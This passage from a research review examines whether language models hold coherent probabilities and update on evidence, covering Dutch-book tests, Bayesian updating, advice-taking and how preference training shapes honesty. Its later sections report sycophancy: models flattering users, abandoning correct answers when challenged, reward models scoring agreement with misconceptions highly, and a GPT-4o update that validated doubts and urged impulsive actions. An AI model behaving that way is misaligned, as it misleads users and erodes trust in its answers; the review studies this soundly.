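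In every model, larger gaps between two estimates of the same number went with less accurate answers, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly inevitable, because when two estimates disagree widely, at least one must be far from the truth. Someone who found a large gap would still not know which answer to trust. The answer built from the parts was closer to the truth less than half the time.

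The mean gaps come from only 90 cases and the persistent gaps from only 83 instances, so many differences between neighbouring models in the table could be due to chance. The models also ran at different reasoning settings.

### How the probability is obtained

Andrews and Sarkar and Potash had the models write their probabilities down. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence by the probabilities of its possible replies, and the two methods can give very different results. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. The researchers first measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with "yes" or "no", which is close to Hofweber and colleagues' formula. By this method, the sum was off by 0.293 on average and was usually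 too low. In 196 of 480 pairs of questions, the model leaned towards "no" on both. When the model wrote its probabilities down, the sum was off by 0.122 on average and tended to be slightly too high.

So the same model's credences can appear too low or too high, depending on the method. Even if only one method measures them, these results don't show which. Li and colleagues found the problem even in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text and that its developer describes as trained for calibrated decisions. Its average miss was smaller, at 0.064, but when it judged three labels of which exactly one applied, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

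### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) reach a conclusion nearly opposite to the view that many models have nothing stable enough to call a belief, which these results might suggest. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. For each case, they asked 16 questions about one unknown fact, such as whether the patient has the disease. Three were about how likely it was, and 13 called for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

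They then tested whether a single number per case, z, could account for all the answers. They treated z as the model's degree of belief and assumed that the probability of saying yes to decision j rises with it:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0$$

where logit is again the log-odds. The constants α_j and β_j set the belief at which the model switches from no to yes on that question, and how sharply it switches. After estimating them on some cases, the researchers took new cases, inferred z from one group of answers and predicted the others.

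For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability contained over 90% of the predictive information in all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much harder to predict.

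The studies can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose a model is asked how likely each of three patients is to have a disease, and it answers 15%, 35% and 65%. Asked how likely each is to be free of it, the model answers 95%, 75% and 45%. Each patient's two probabilities sum to 110%, so a bettor could make a sure profit on every patient. But both sets put the patients in the same order of risk, and anyone who had seen the first set could predict the second. In Smolin and Wilder's method, α_j and β_j absorb any distortion that affects a question in the same way every time. All 16 of their questions also concern a single fact, so the questions could not reveal a failure to add up the probabilities of different events.

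The size of the errors also matters. Potash's best models were off by less than two percentage points on average, which rarely changes how patients rank by risk, since one patient's risk may be 5% and another's 60%. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also notes that a decision maker can have real beliefs, and act on them, even if those beliefs don't form a valid probability distribution.

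Smolin and Wilder tested the numerical scale in one way, by presenting the same decision in three forms. The first was an instruction to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least one third. In the second, missing a case of the disease was twice as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third was a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. In all three, someone who only wanted the best average result should say yes when the probability of disease is above one third. Weaker models switched from no to yes at different probabilities depending on the form, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

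On an interpretationist view, this is evidence that capable models have beliefs, since attributing beliefs to them predicts what they do. But it isn't clear whether those beliefs belong to the trained model or to a single conversation. The researchers had two of the models write several lines of reasoning about the same patient, then asked for the probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. This suggests that different conversations with the same model share much of a belief, but that the model can reach different views of the same patient depending on the reasoning it writes.

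### Betting against one's own forecast

The bets in the Dutch-book studies are imaginary. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) had models choose bets themselves. They asked seven models for the probabilities of future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed each model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event 60% when the market says 45% should bet that it will happen.

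No model bet on the side its own forecast favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their forecasts in most cases. The models generally knew how to bet, since most of them handled examples such as a fair coin toss correctly. Their bets were also fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90 between a model's choices under two different betting goals. A model might reasonably revise its forecast after seeing the market's figure, but if it moved only part of the way from 60% to the market's 45%, it should still bet that the event will happen.

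Smolin and Wilder found a much closer match between probabilities and decisions than Pal and colleagues did, and several differences could explain this. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models are newer, and their prompts had the models reason before every answer, while some of Pal and colleagues' prompts required a single-letter answer. A market bet is also a stricter test. If a forecast is only a few points from the market's figure, a small change in the model's estimate between the two questions is enough to put the bet on the wrong side, but a change that small would barely affect the ranking of very different patients.

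The link with ability is also weaker here than in the forecasting studies. Pal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would act on its stated beliefs, and in some cases the better calibrated models acted less consistently with their beliefs. The models' updates on new medical evidence also departed widely from Bayes' theorem.

Another test was whether models defend the answers they are most confident in. The researchers told the model that each answer was wrong, then scored how it responded. A score of 1 meant the model kept its answers more often whenever its confidence was higher, and −1 meant the reverse. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Here too, a model's apparent consistency depended on how the researchers measured its beliefs. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.04 when they took its confidence from token probabilities, but 0.59 when they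 estimated it by sampling repeated answers.

### Preferences

Preferences can also be inconsistent, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of more capable models fit a consistent scale of values better. According to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), they used a Thurstonian model, which assumes that each option's value varies randomly around an average and that the option with the higher value at the time is chosen. A good fit shows that a language model's choices are orderly, but a language model that merely reported what most people prefer would also look orderly wherever people largely agree. As with Smolin and Wilder's belief scores, one scale can predict choices well even if the language model contradicts itself on some of them. The result is therefore weak evidence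 that language models avoid inconsistent preferences *because* they are inconsistent.

### Base models

Most of these experiments used post-trained models, but Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, also tested base models. They asked models many sets of questions, such as whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings. They counted how often a model that accepted the first two statements in a set also accepted the third. The base version of Mistral 7B and the version trained to follow instructions scored the same on this measure and were equally accurate.

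This is what we would expect if the model had learned to draw such inferences in pretraining. But a model that answered yes to every question would score perfectly for coherence on this test, and one that had memorised facts about blackbirds could pass without drawing any inference. The test also uses only yes-or-no answers. None of these studies compared a base model with its post-trained version on whether their probabilities add up, which is where the finished models differed most.

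## How models weigh evidence and change their minds

A forecaster who ignored all news could keep her probabilities coherent for years. To reason well, she also has to change them by the right amount when evidence comes in. Under Bayes' theorem, she should multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose you know that a friend's favourite novelist is either Austen or Dickens, and you think Dickens is three times as likely. She mentions that she enjoys subtle irony, a remark you would expect from 60% of Austen's admirers and 10% of Dickens's. The likelihood ratio is 60/10 = 6, so the odds on Austen go from 1:3 to 6:3, and the probability of Austen goes from 25% to 67%. In natural logarithms, this multiplication becomes an addition, −1.10 + 1.79 = 0.69, and the remark adds 1.79 to the log-odds on Austen whatever you believed before.

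### Updating in base models

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, ran this kind of test on base models. They took all the quantities from the probabilities that a model gives to particular words:

1. For the prior, the model reads "My favourite author is", and the researchers record the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as continuations.
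2. For the likelihood, it reads "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading", and they record the probability of "social observers". They repeat this with Shakespeare's name.
3. For the posterior, it reads "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is", and they record the probabilities of the two names again.

Each reading happens in a separate run, so the model can't consult its other answers. If c₁ and c₂ are the two authors and x is the evidence, the update that Bayes' theorem requires and the update that the model makes are

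$$\Delta_{\text{expected}}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}}=\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the observed and expected updates over 6,460 such comparisons. These cover ten categories, including novelists, and GPT-4o wrote the items. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each of five families. The slope is how much the observed update rises for each unit of expected update, and a perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 1.

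| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64% → 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 64% → 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70% → 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 74% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74% → 76% |

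Across all the models tested, the coefficient rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with a correlation of r = 0.906. It also rose with scores on four of six standard tests of ability. But the best model still moved in the wrong direction in about a quarter of the comparisons; random guessing would do so in half.

Every model also updated too little. The slope for the larger Llama model was 0.457, so evidence that should have moved its log-odds by 2 moved them by about 0.9 on average. That evidence should have multiplied the odds by 7.4, but the model multiplied them by only 2.5. Starting from 50%, it would end at 71% instead of 88%.

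Some of the shortfall may come from measurement error. Random error in the expected updates would flatten the slope even for a model that updated perfectly. This error is probably large, because each expected update depends on the probability of an exact phrase, sometimes a whole clause. Imran and colleagues did find flatter slopes where the evidence phrase was less probable, but they leave the cause open.

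The test has a more basic problem because it compares texts written in different orders. People who name a favourite author first may not be the same people who describe their tastes first, and the two kinds of text can have different statistics without violating probability theory. A perfect predictor of human writing could therefore score below 1.

A model can also score well without much reasoning. If "subtle irony" and "Jane Austen" often occur together, each makes the other more probable, and by the same factor if the probabilities are correct. A model that has learned which phrases go together will therefore tend to update in the right direction. Such updates do conform to Bayes' theorem, but the model may not have weighed any evidence to make them.

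Fluri and colleagues had found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although GPT-4 did better on their other checks. Imran and colleagues suspect that the choice of measure explains the conflict. A measure based on the size of the errors favours models that make small updates. In the extreme case, a model that gives every word the same probability has expected and observed updates of zero, and so makes no errors. Correlation ignores the scale of the updates, so a model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would score a perfect 1. The slope is therefore needed alongside the correlation.

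These are still the most direct results on whether pretraining alone teaches models to update, and they are mildly encouraging. But the models are small by 2026 standards, and the probability of a name after "My favourite author is" is only a stand-in for belief. Imran and colleagues say it is unclear how well this probability matches whatever guides a model's actions.

Another test is based on the rule that a Bayesian's credence now must equal the average of the credences she might have after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. In the Austen example, there was a 22.5% chance that the friend would mention irony. If she does, the probability of Austen rises to 67%, and if she doesn't, it falls to 13%. The weighted average is 25%, the same as the starting probability. Statisticians call this the martingale property. According to the review *Everything Is Prediction*,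 language models only partly pass tests of it, and their predictions depend on the order in which they see examples, even where the order should make no difference.

### First answers and second opinions

In conversation, new evidence often comes from somebody disagreeing with the model's answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They gave 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers, to Google's Gemma 3 12B. After the model answered, a second message introduced an invented adviser, described as another language model that was right on a stated percentage of such questions, from 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it, or was blanked out.

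In half of the conditions, Gemma could see its first answer when it made its final choice. In the other half, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". They had already recorded Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities, so they could compare its confidence before and after even when the first answer was hidden, which nobody can do with human subjects.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. Kumaran and colleagues also worked out how confident Gemma should have been in its first answer, given its initial confidence and the adviser's accuracy, and compared this with how confident it was:

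| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| No answer given | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

Positive numbers mean overconfidence. When Gemma received no advice and couldn't see its first answer, its confidence was almost exactly right. Seeing that answer again made it overconfident by 21 percentage points, though the answer gave it no new information. When the advice disagreed with its first answer and that answer was hidden, Gemma was underconfident by 30 points. The fairly small error in the last entry seems to come from two errors that partly cancel.

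Gemma's confidence changed 1.095 times as much as Bayes' theorem prescribes in response to agreement, but 2.58 times as much in response to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds that the model is right should go from 4:1 to 12:7, so its confidence should fall to 63% and it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as far, it would drop to 37% and the model would switch.

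Gemma also gave weight to advice that was worth nothing. With two options, a reasoner should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than her own confidence. With the first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched even when it had much more confidence than that:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept its answer | Confidence above which it should have |
|---|---|---|
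| 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.70 |

The message to Gemma said that 50% accuracy was random chance on a question with two options. Gemma switched its answer more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, but it acted as if every adviser were much more reliable than the message had stated.

The researchers tested whether Gemma kept visible answers just by copying them. They asked it which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma then changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so its answers still depended on the question. In another version, they told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different language model. Seeing the answer then made little difference, as Gemma changed it in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

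Kumaran and colleagues attribute the first effect to a drive for self-consistency. There may be a simpler explanation. In human writing, people who have just given an answer usually stand by it, so a model that predicts what a speaker will do next should predict this of the speaker it is writing for, but not of anyone else. On either account, coherence norms don't require this kind of consistency. They forbid holding two contradictory judgments at once, but they don't give a judgment extra weight because it has been written down.

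GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer when they could see it. GPT-4o overweighted disagreement too, but this couldn't be checked for o1-preview because OpenAI did not expose its token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made the models too deferential, as in sycophancy. That would not explain why the models overweighted agreement so little, or why seeing an answer made them more likely to keep it.

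The two experiments differ in almost everything besides the models' training stage, so they can't show that pretraining makes models under-react to evidence and post-training makes them over-react. One measures how a remark about irony changes the probability of an author's name, and the other measures how an explicit contradiction changes a choice between two numbers. To test the claim, researchers could give the adviser test to a base model and to its post-trained version.

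### Good evidence and relevant evidence

Unlike the advisers in that experiment, web pages don't come with a stated accuracy, so a model that searches the web has to judge from the page itself how much weight to give it. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with real web pages arguing for each answer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only those texts, and recorded which side it took. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model sided with it, across several opposing paragraphs and both orders of presentation.

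They then had another model edit the paragraphs, and compared the results with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Some edits added scientific references or more information, or made the tone more objective, all of which tend to make text more credible to people. These edits had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised it substantially.

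The five models in the study included GPT-4 and Llama 2 and are now well out of date. Wan and colleagues present the result as a gap between models and people, but people's habits aren't the right standard here. References that a language model has added to a paragraph are poor evidence that its conclusion is true, and so is a neutral tone, which anyone can adopt, so it might be sensible to ignore them. Being swayed by the added line is much harder to excuse. The line is as likely to appear on a page that is wrong as on one that is right, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't have affected the models' judgements.

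The models were also bad at judging what persuaded them. When the researchers asked them to rate how convincing a paragraph was on a scale from 1 to 5, the ratings were only weakly related to how often the paragraph won.

Later work separates the source from the message. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses conflicting facts that are equally plausible, attributed to such sources as newspapers, governments and social media, so that only the source can favour one over the other. *The SMeL Test* (2025) includes questions for which the only available source is fictional or has no author, and a model passes by declining to answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) stages a group conversation in which one source's numerical estimate differs from the others', and measures how far the model follows that source:

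$$\text{SPI}=\frac{\hat y-c}{a-c}$$

Here a is that source's estimate, c is the average of the others' estimates and ŷ is the model's. Suppose one person estimates that a repair will cost $800 and three others estimate $400. Someone with no reason to trust any of them more than the rest would average all four estimates and get $500, which gives an index of 0.25. If the index rises when the first person writes more impressively but has no better grounds for the estimate, the model is treating presentation as evidence.

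*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that stronger evidence raised models' confidence but not always their accuracy, and that models did not reliably treat contradictory evidence as counting against a claim. The second finding is in some tension with Gemma's over-reaction to disagreement. Perhaps an adviser who says "the answer is a" influences a model more than a document that merely conflicts with its answer, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

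### Learning to update from examples

If models update badly, it might be because next-token predictors can't do better, or because their training never required it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give good evidence for the second explanation. They had models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learned which one the user wanted. The user never stated their preferences, so the model had to infer them from the user's choices.

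There were 624 possible users, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' theorem exactly. This program, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 as equally likely. When the user picks a flight, it rules out every possible user who would have picked a different one and scales up the probabilities of the rest. It recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

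The language models were far behind. Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight that Qiu and colleagues tested, went from 45% to 58%. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, and three smaller models hardly rose above guessing. Human volunteers went from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step or extending the conversation to 30 rounds didn't help much. Base models did no better, which is a reason not to read too much into their scores on favourite authors, since human text contains plenty about who likes irony but nothing about what this particular user wants from a flight.

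Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models in two ways, using ten conversations for each simulated user. One version of each model learned to imitate an all-knowing assistant that always recommended the right flight. The other learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations in the final round, on flights and on two tasks that weren't part of the training:

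| Task | Model | Before | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

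The Bayesian Assistant is a better teacher than an assistant that always knows the right answer, even though it is often wrong. This is probably because the evidence so far determines its guess but doesn't determine the right answer. Suppose a user has chosen only cheap flights so far, but she cares most about leaving early. The all-knowing assistant will recommend an expensive early flight before anything in the conversation supports it. A model that imitates this assistant learns that recommendations only sometimes follow from the evidence.

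The hotel task has almost the same structure as the flight task, so the gains there aren't surprising. Shopping is a better test of transfer because it uses real products with long descriptions, and nobody could write down all possible preferences in advance. Training directly on shopping still gave better results than training on flights.

The researchers also collected choices from 500 real people. The models without extra training did well with these users from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights, which matched the models' initial assumptions. But these models didn't improve as they saw more of a person's choices, so pretraining seems to have given them sensible starting credences about people without a reliable way to revise them. The models trained on Bayesian guesses did improve, and they beat the Bayesian Assistant itself, which assumes that users always act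 on fixed preferences. The real users often contradicted their stated preferences.

### What the trained models do with their beliefs

A model can recommend the same flights as a Bayesian program without working like one. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) examines the inner workings of Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly the versions of Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations 84% of the time, and the version trained on right answers did so 69% of the time. When the first version disagreed, it tended to favour the Assistant's second choice over its third. Shuffling the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, as Bayes' theorem requires.

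The researchers used linear probes to read credences about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained models, and the readings were more accurate for the model trained on Bayesian guesses. They then overwrote these credences to test whether the models used them. For example, they inserted the internal pattern typical of a user who strongly prefers low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on Bayesian guesses got this right 77% of the time. The one trained on right answers got it right 52% of the time, about chance, so it seems to have represented beliefs about the user without acting on them much.

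A calculation supports this. The researchers put the credences they had read from each model into the Bayesian Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, agreement with the Assistant rose only from 84% to 86%, so it was already using its beliefs almost fully, and its remaining errors come mostly from the beliefs themselves. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so some of its errors also come from failing to use its beliefs fully.

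The model trained on Bayesian guesses doesn't seem to update round by round the way the Assistant does. When the researchers restricted its attention so that information could pass only from each round to the next, its agreement with the Assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When they let it gather evidence from all the rounds at once but not build up a running belief, agreement fell only to 68%. Both restrictions lowered agreement, but the pattern fits what Piotrowski and colleagues found in much smaller networks, where attention combined all the earlier evidence in one step.

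This is some of the clearest evidence that a norm of reasoning can partly govern a language model, meaning that an internal belief shaped by the norm helps produce the answer. But pretraining on human text had left these models close to guessing, and they learned the norm afterwards from a program that applied Bayes' theorem. Pretraining may still have supplied most of what they needed, since training on a few thousand conversations about flights also improved their judgment of shirts. Giving the same training to a network with no pretraining, or to one pretrained on text that contains little argument, would show how much pretraining contributed.

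## What training on human approval does to honesty about evidence

Developers more often train assistants to give answers people prefer than to learn from a program that applies Bayes' theorem. People generally prefer accurate answers, but they also tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

### How preference training works

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how reinforcement learning from human feedback changes a model's answers. In this method, raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each response. Developers then train the original model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from its starting probabilities.

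In the most common version, the reward model's scores r imply that a rater prefers response y to response y′ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

A response that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73% of comparisons. If the tuning worked perfectly, the new probability of response y to prompt x would be

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

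where β is the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the model move further towards high scores.

In an invented example, a user gives the wrong date for a battle. Before tuning, the model corrects the user with probability 0.7 and agrees with probability 0.3. If agreeing scores one point higher and β is 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of agreeing by e² ≈ 7.4, from 3:7 to about 22:7. The probability of agreeing rises to 0.76. If raters had favoured the correction by the same margin, its probability would have risen from 0.70 to 0.95.

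The calculation has the same form as Bayes' theorem in odds, with the reward in place of the likelihood ratio. The model's answers shift as if it had found strong evidence for the user's date, but the shift comes only from raters' preference for agreement. The model may still represent the correct date internally and be able to tell good evidence from bad.

The same reward has much less effect on a model that is already sure. If the model had agreed with the user 1% of the time before tuning, it would have agreed only 7% of the time afterwards.

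### When tuning increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, ideal tuning makes a model more likely to agree exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones, where r is a response's reward and a smaller β means stronger tuning. With weak tuning, the result nearly always depends on which group has the higher average reward. With strong tuning, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average.

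Suppose every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing responses score 0, but one in ten is unusually charming and scores 4. Corrections have the higher average score, so weak tuning (β = 4) reduces agreement slightly, from 30% to 28%. Stronger tuning (β = 1) raises it to 50%, because it gives much more weight to the charming responses.

The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user who suggests or defends a wrong answer to a factual question. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The language model was following instructions to agree or to correct, so its responses may differ from what a model would write without those instructions.

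They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses made the selected one agree with the user more often where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often where it had favoured correction. So optimising for approval can make a model more or less likely to agree with users, depending on what the reward model has learned to score highly.

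### What raters reward

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model shifts its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want, without new evidence. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, using four tasks:

- The assistants commented on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and were more positive if the user claimed to like or to have written them.
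- They often abandoned correct answers when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it hadn't made on 98% of questions.
- They gave less accurate answers when the user suggested a wrong one, even if the user added "but I'm really not sure". Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.
- They discussed famous poems under the name of the wrong poet if the user had made that mistake, although they could identify the right one when asked.

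The researchers also examined 15,000 comparisons from data Anthropic used for preference training. They had GPT-4 label the responses for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used the labels to predict which response the rater had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

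In a further test, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored responses that agreed with a user's misconception and responses that corrected it, across 266 misconceptions. The agreeing response scored higher 95% of the time when the correction gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

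Those raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had less reason to feel flattered by agreement. They couldn't look anything up, and the researchers had selected each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts for its high score. Some raters may have shared the misconceptions, and others may have found the responses persuasive. In preference training, an honest mistake by a rater has the same effect as a liking for flattery, because the reward model is trained only on which response the rater chose.

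Two forms of sycophancy increased as reinforcement learning optimised Claude 2 for its reward model, but using the same reward model to choose the highest-scoring of several responses from an older model reduced two forms. Sycophancy was present before the reinforcement learning began, so some of it came from earlier training.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

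The update added a reward based on whether users gave ChatGPT's responses a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

OpenAI's automated evaluations before the release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But a trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal that it pleases them too much. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model.

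Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response. Someone who believes a wrong date will see a correction as an error and rate the response lower, even if they don't care about flattery. Thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, so the episode fits the conjecture, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

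### Base models and their descendants

If sycophancy came only from training on approval, base models wouldn't have it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this on 13 models, most with seven or eight billion parameters, from five families. Each family included a base model and at least one post-trained version of it.

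The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They looked at questions that the model answered correctly without the sentence, and where the sentence named a wrong option. The model's *lead* is the log-odds of the correct answer over option B without the sentence. The *push* is how much the sentence reduces that lead. The answer switches to B only if the push is at least as large as the lead, so a push of 3 can overturn a lead of 2 but not a lead of 6.

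Every base model shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Post-training largely preserved this ranking of sources, but made the models' margins in favour of their original answers about two to twenty times larger. The post-trained models therefore switched answers less often than their base models, even though suggestions moved them at least as much. Counting only the switches would wrongly suggest that post-training had made them less open to influence.

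The base models did not weigh sources very well. A claim from the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as "One of the listed options is B", which gives no information about which option is correct. Post-training improved this slightly by making models discount the unreliable source a little.

The results were quite different when the user objected after the model had answered. In reply to "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be compared mostly kept their answers and almost never gave up the fifth of those answers with the largest leads. The finished assistants gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

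Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. "I think the answer is B" changed 12–52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61–100% when it came as a reply. The post-trained OLMo-2 models changed all of their most certain answers, but post-trained Qwen2.5 changed only about a quarter of its most certain answers, so post-training doesn't necessarily remove the protection that certainty gives.

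Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than an update on evidence, and Bayes' theorem supports that reading. The same objection from the same user should shift the log-odds by the same amount however certain the model is, so it should overturn answers the model slightly favours and leave strongly favoured ones in place. It could overturn nearly all of the strongly favoured answers only if the user's opinion were extremely good evidence, and nothing in the conversation suggested that it was. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gives too much weight to disagreement, which seems to be part of the same pattern.

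Training on approval does not explain all of these results. In the Tülu 3 family, the model trained only to imitate example responses gave way most often, and preference training then made this less common. In the OLMo-2 family, giving way became more common at every stage. Perhaps the example conversations often show the assistant apologising and backing down. Yao and colleagues also cite studies with conflicting findings. In a 2026 study by Genadi and colleagues, small base models gave up about half of their answers when challenged, but in another by Blank and colleagues, this behaviour grew mainly during preference training.

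The base models' steadiness isn't strong evidence that norms of evidence govern them, either, because they may just be predicting that people stand by their answers. The study also didn't test models that reason before answering, or conversations that go beyond one objection, so its results may not apply to the leading assistants of 2026. Studies are hard to compare in any case. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy and points out that researchers have not checked them against how people perceive the responses.

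### Confidence before and after post-training

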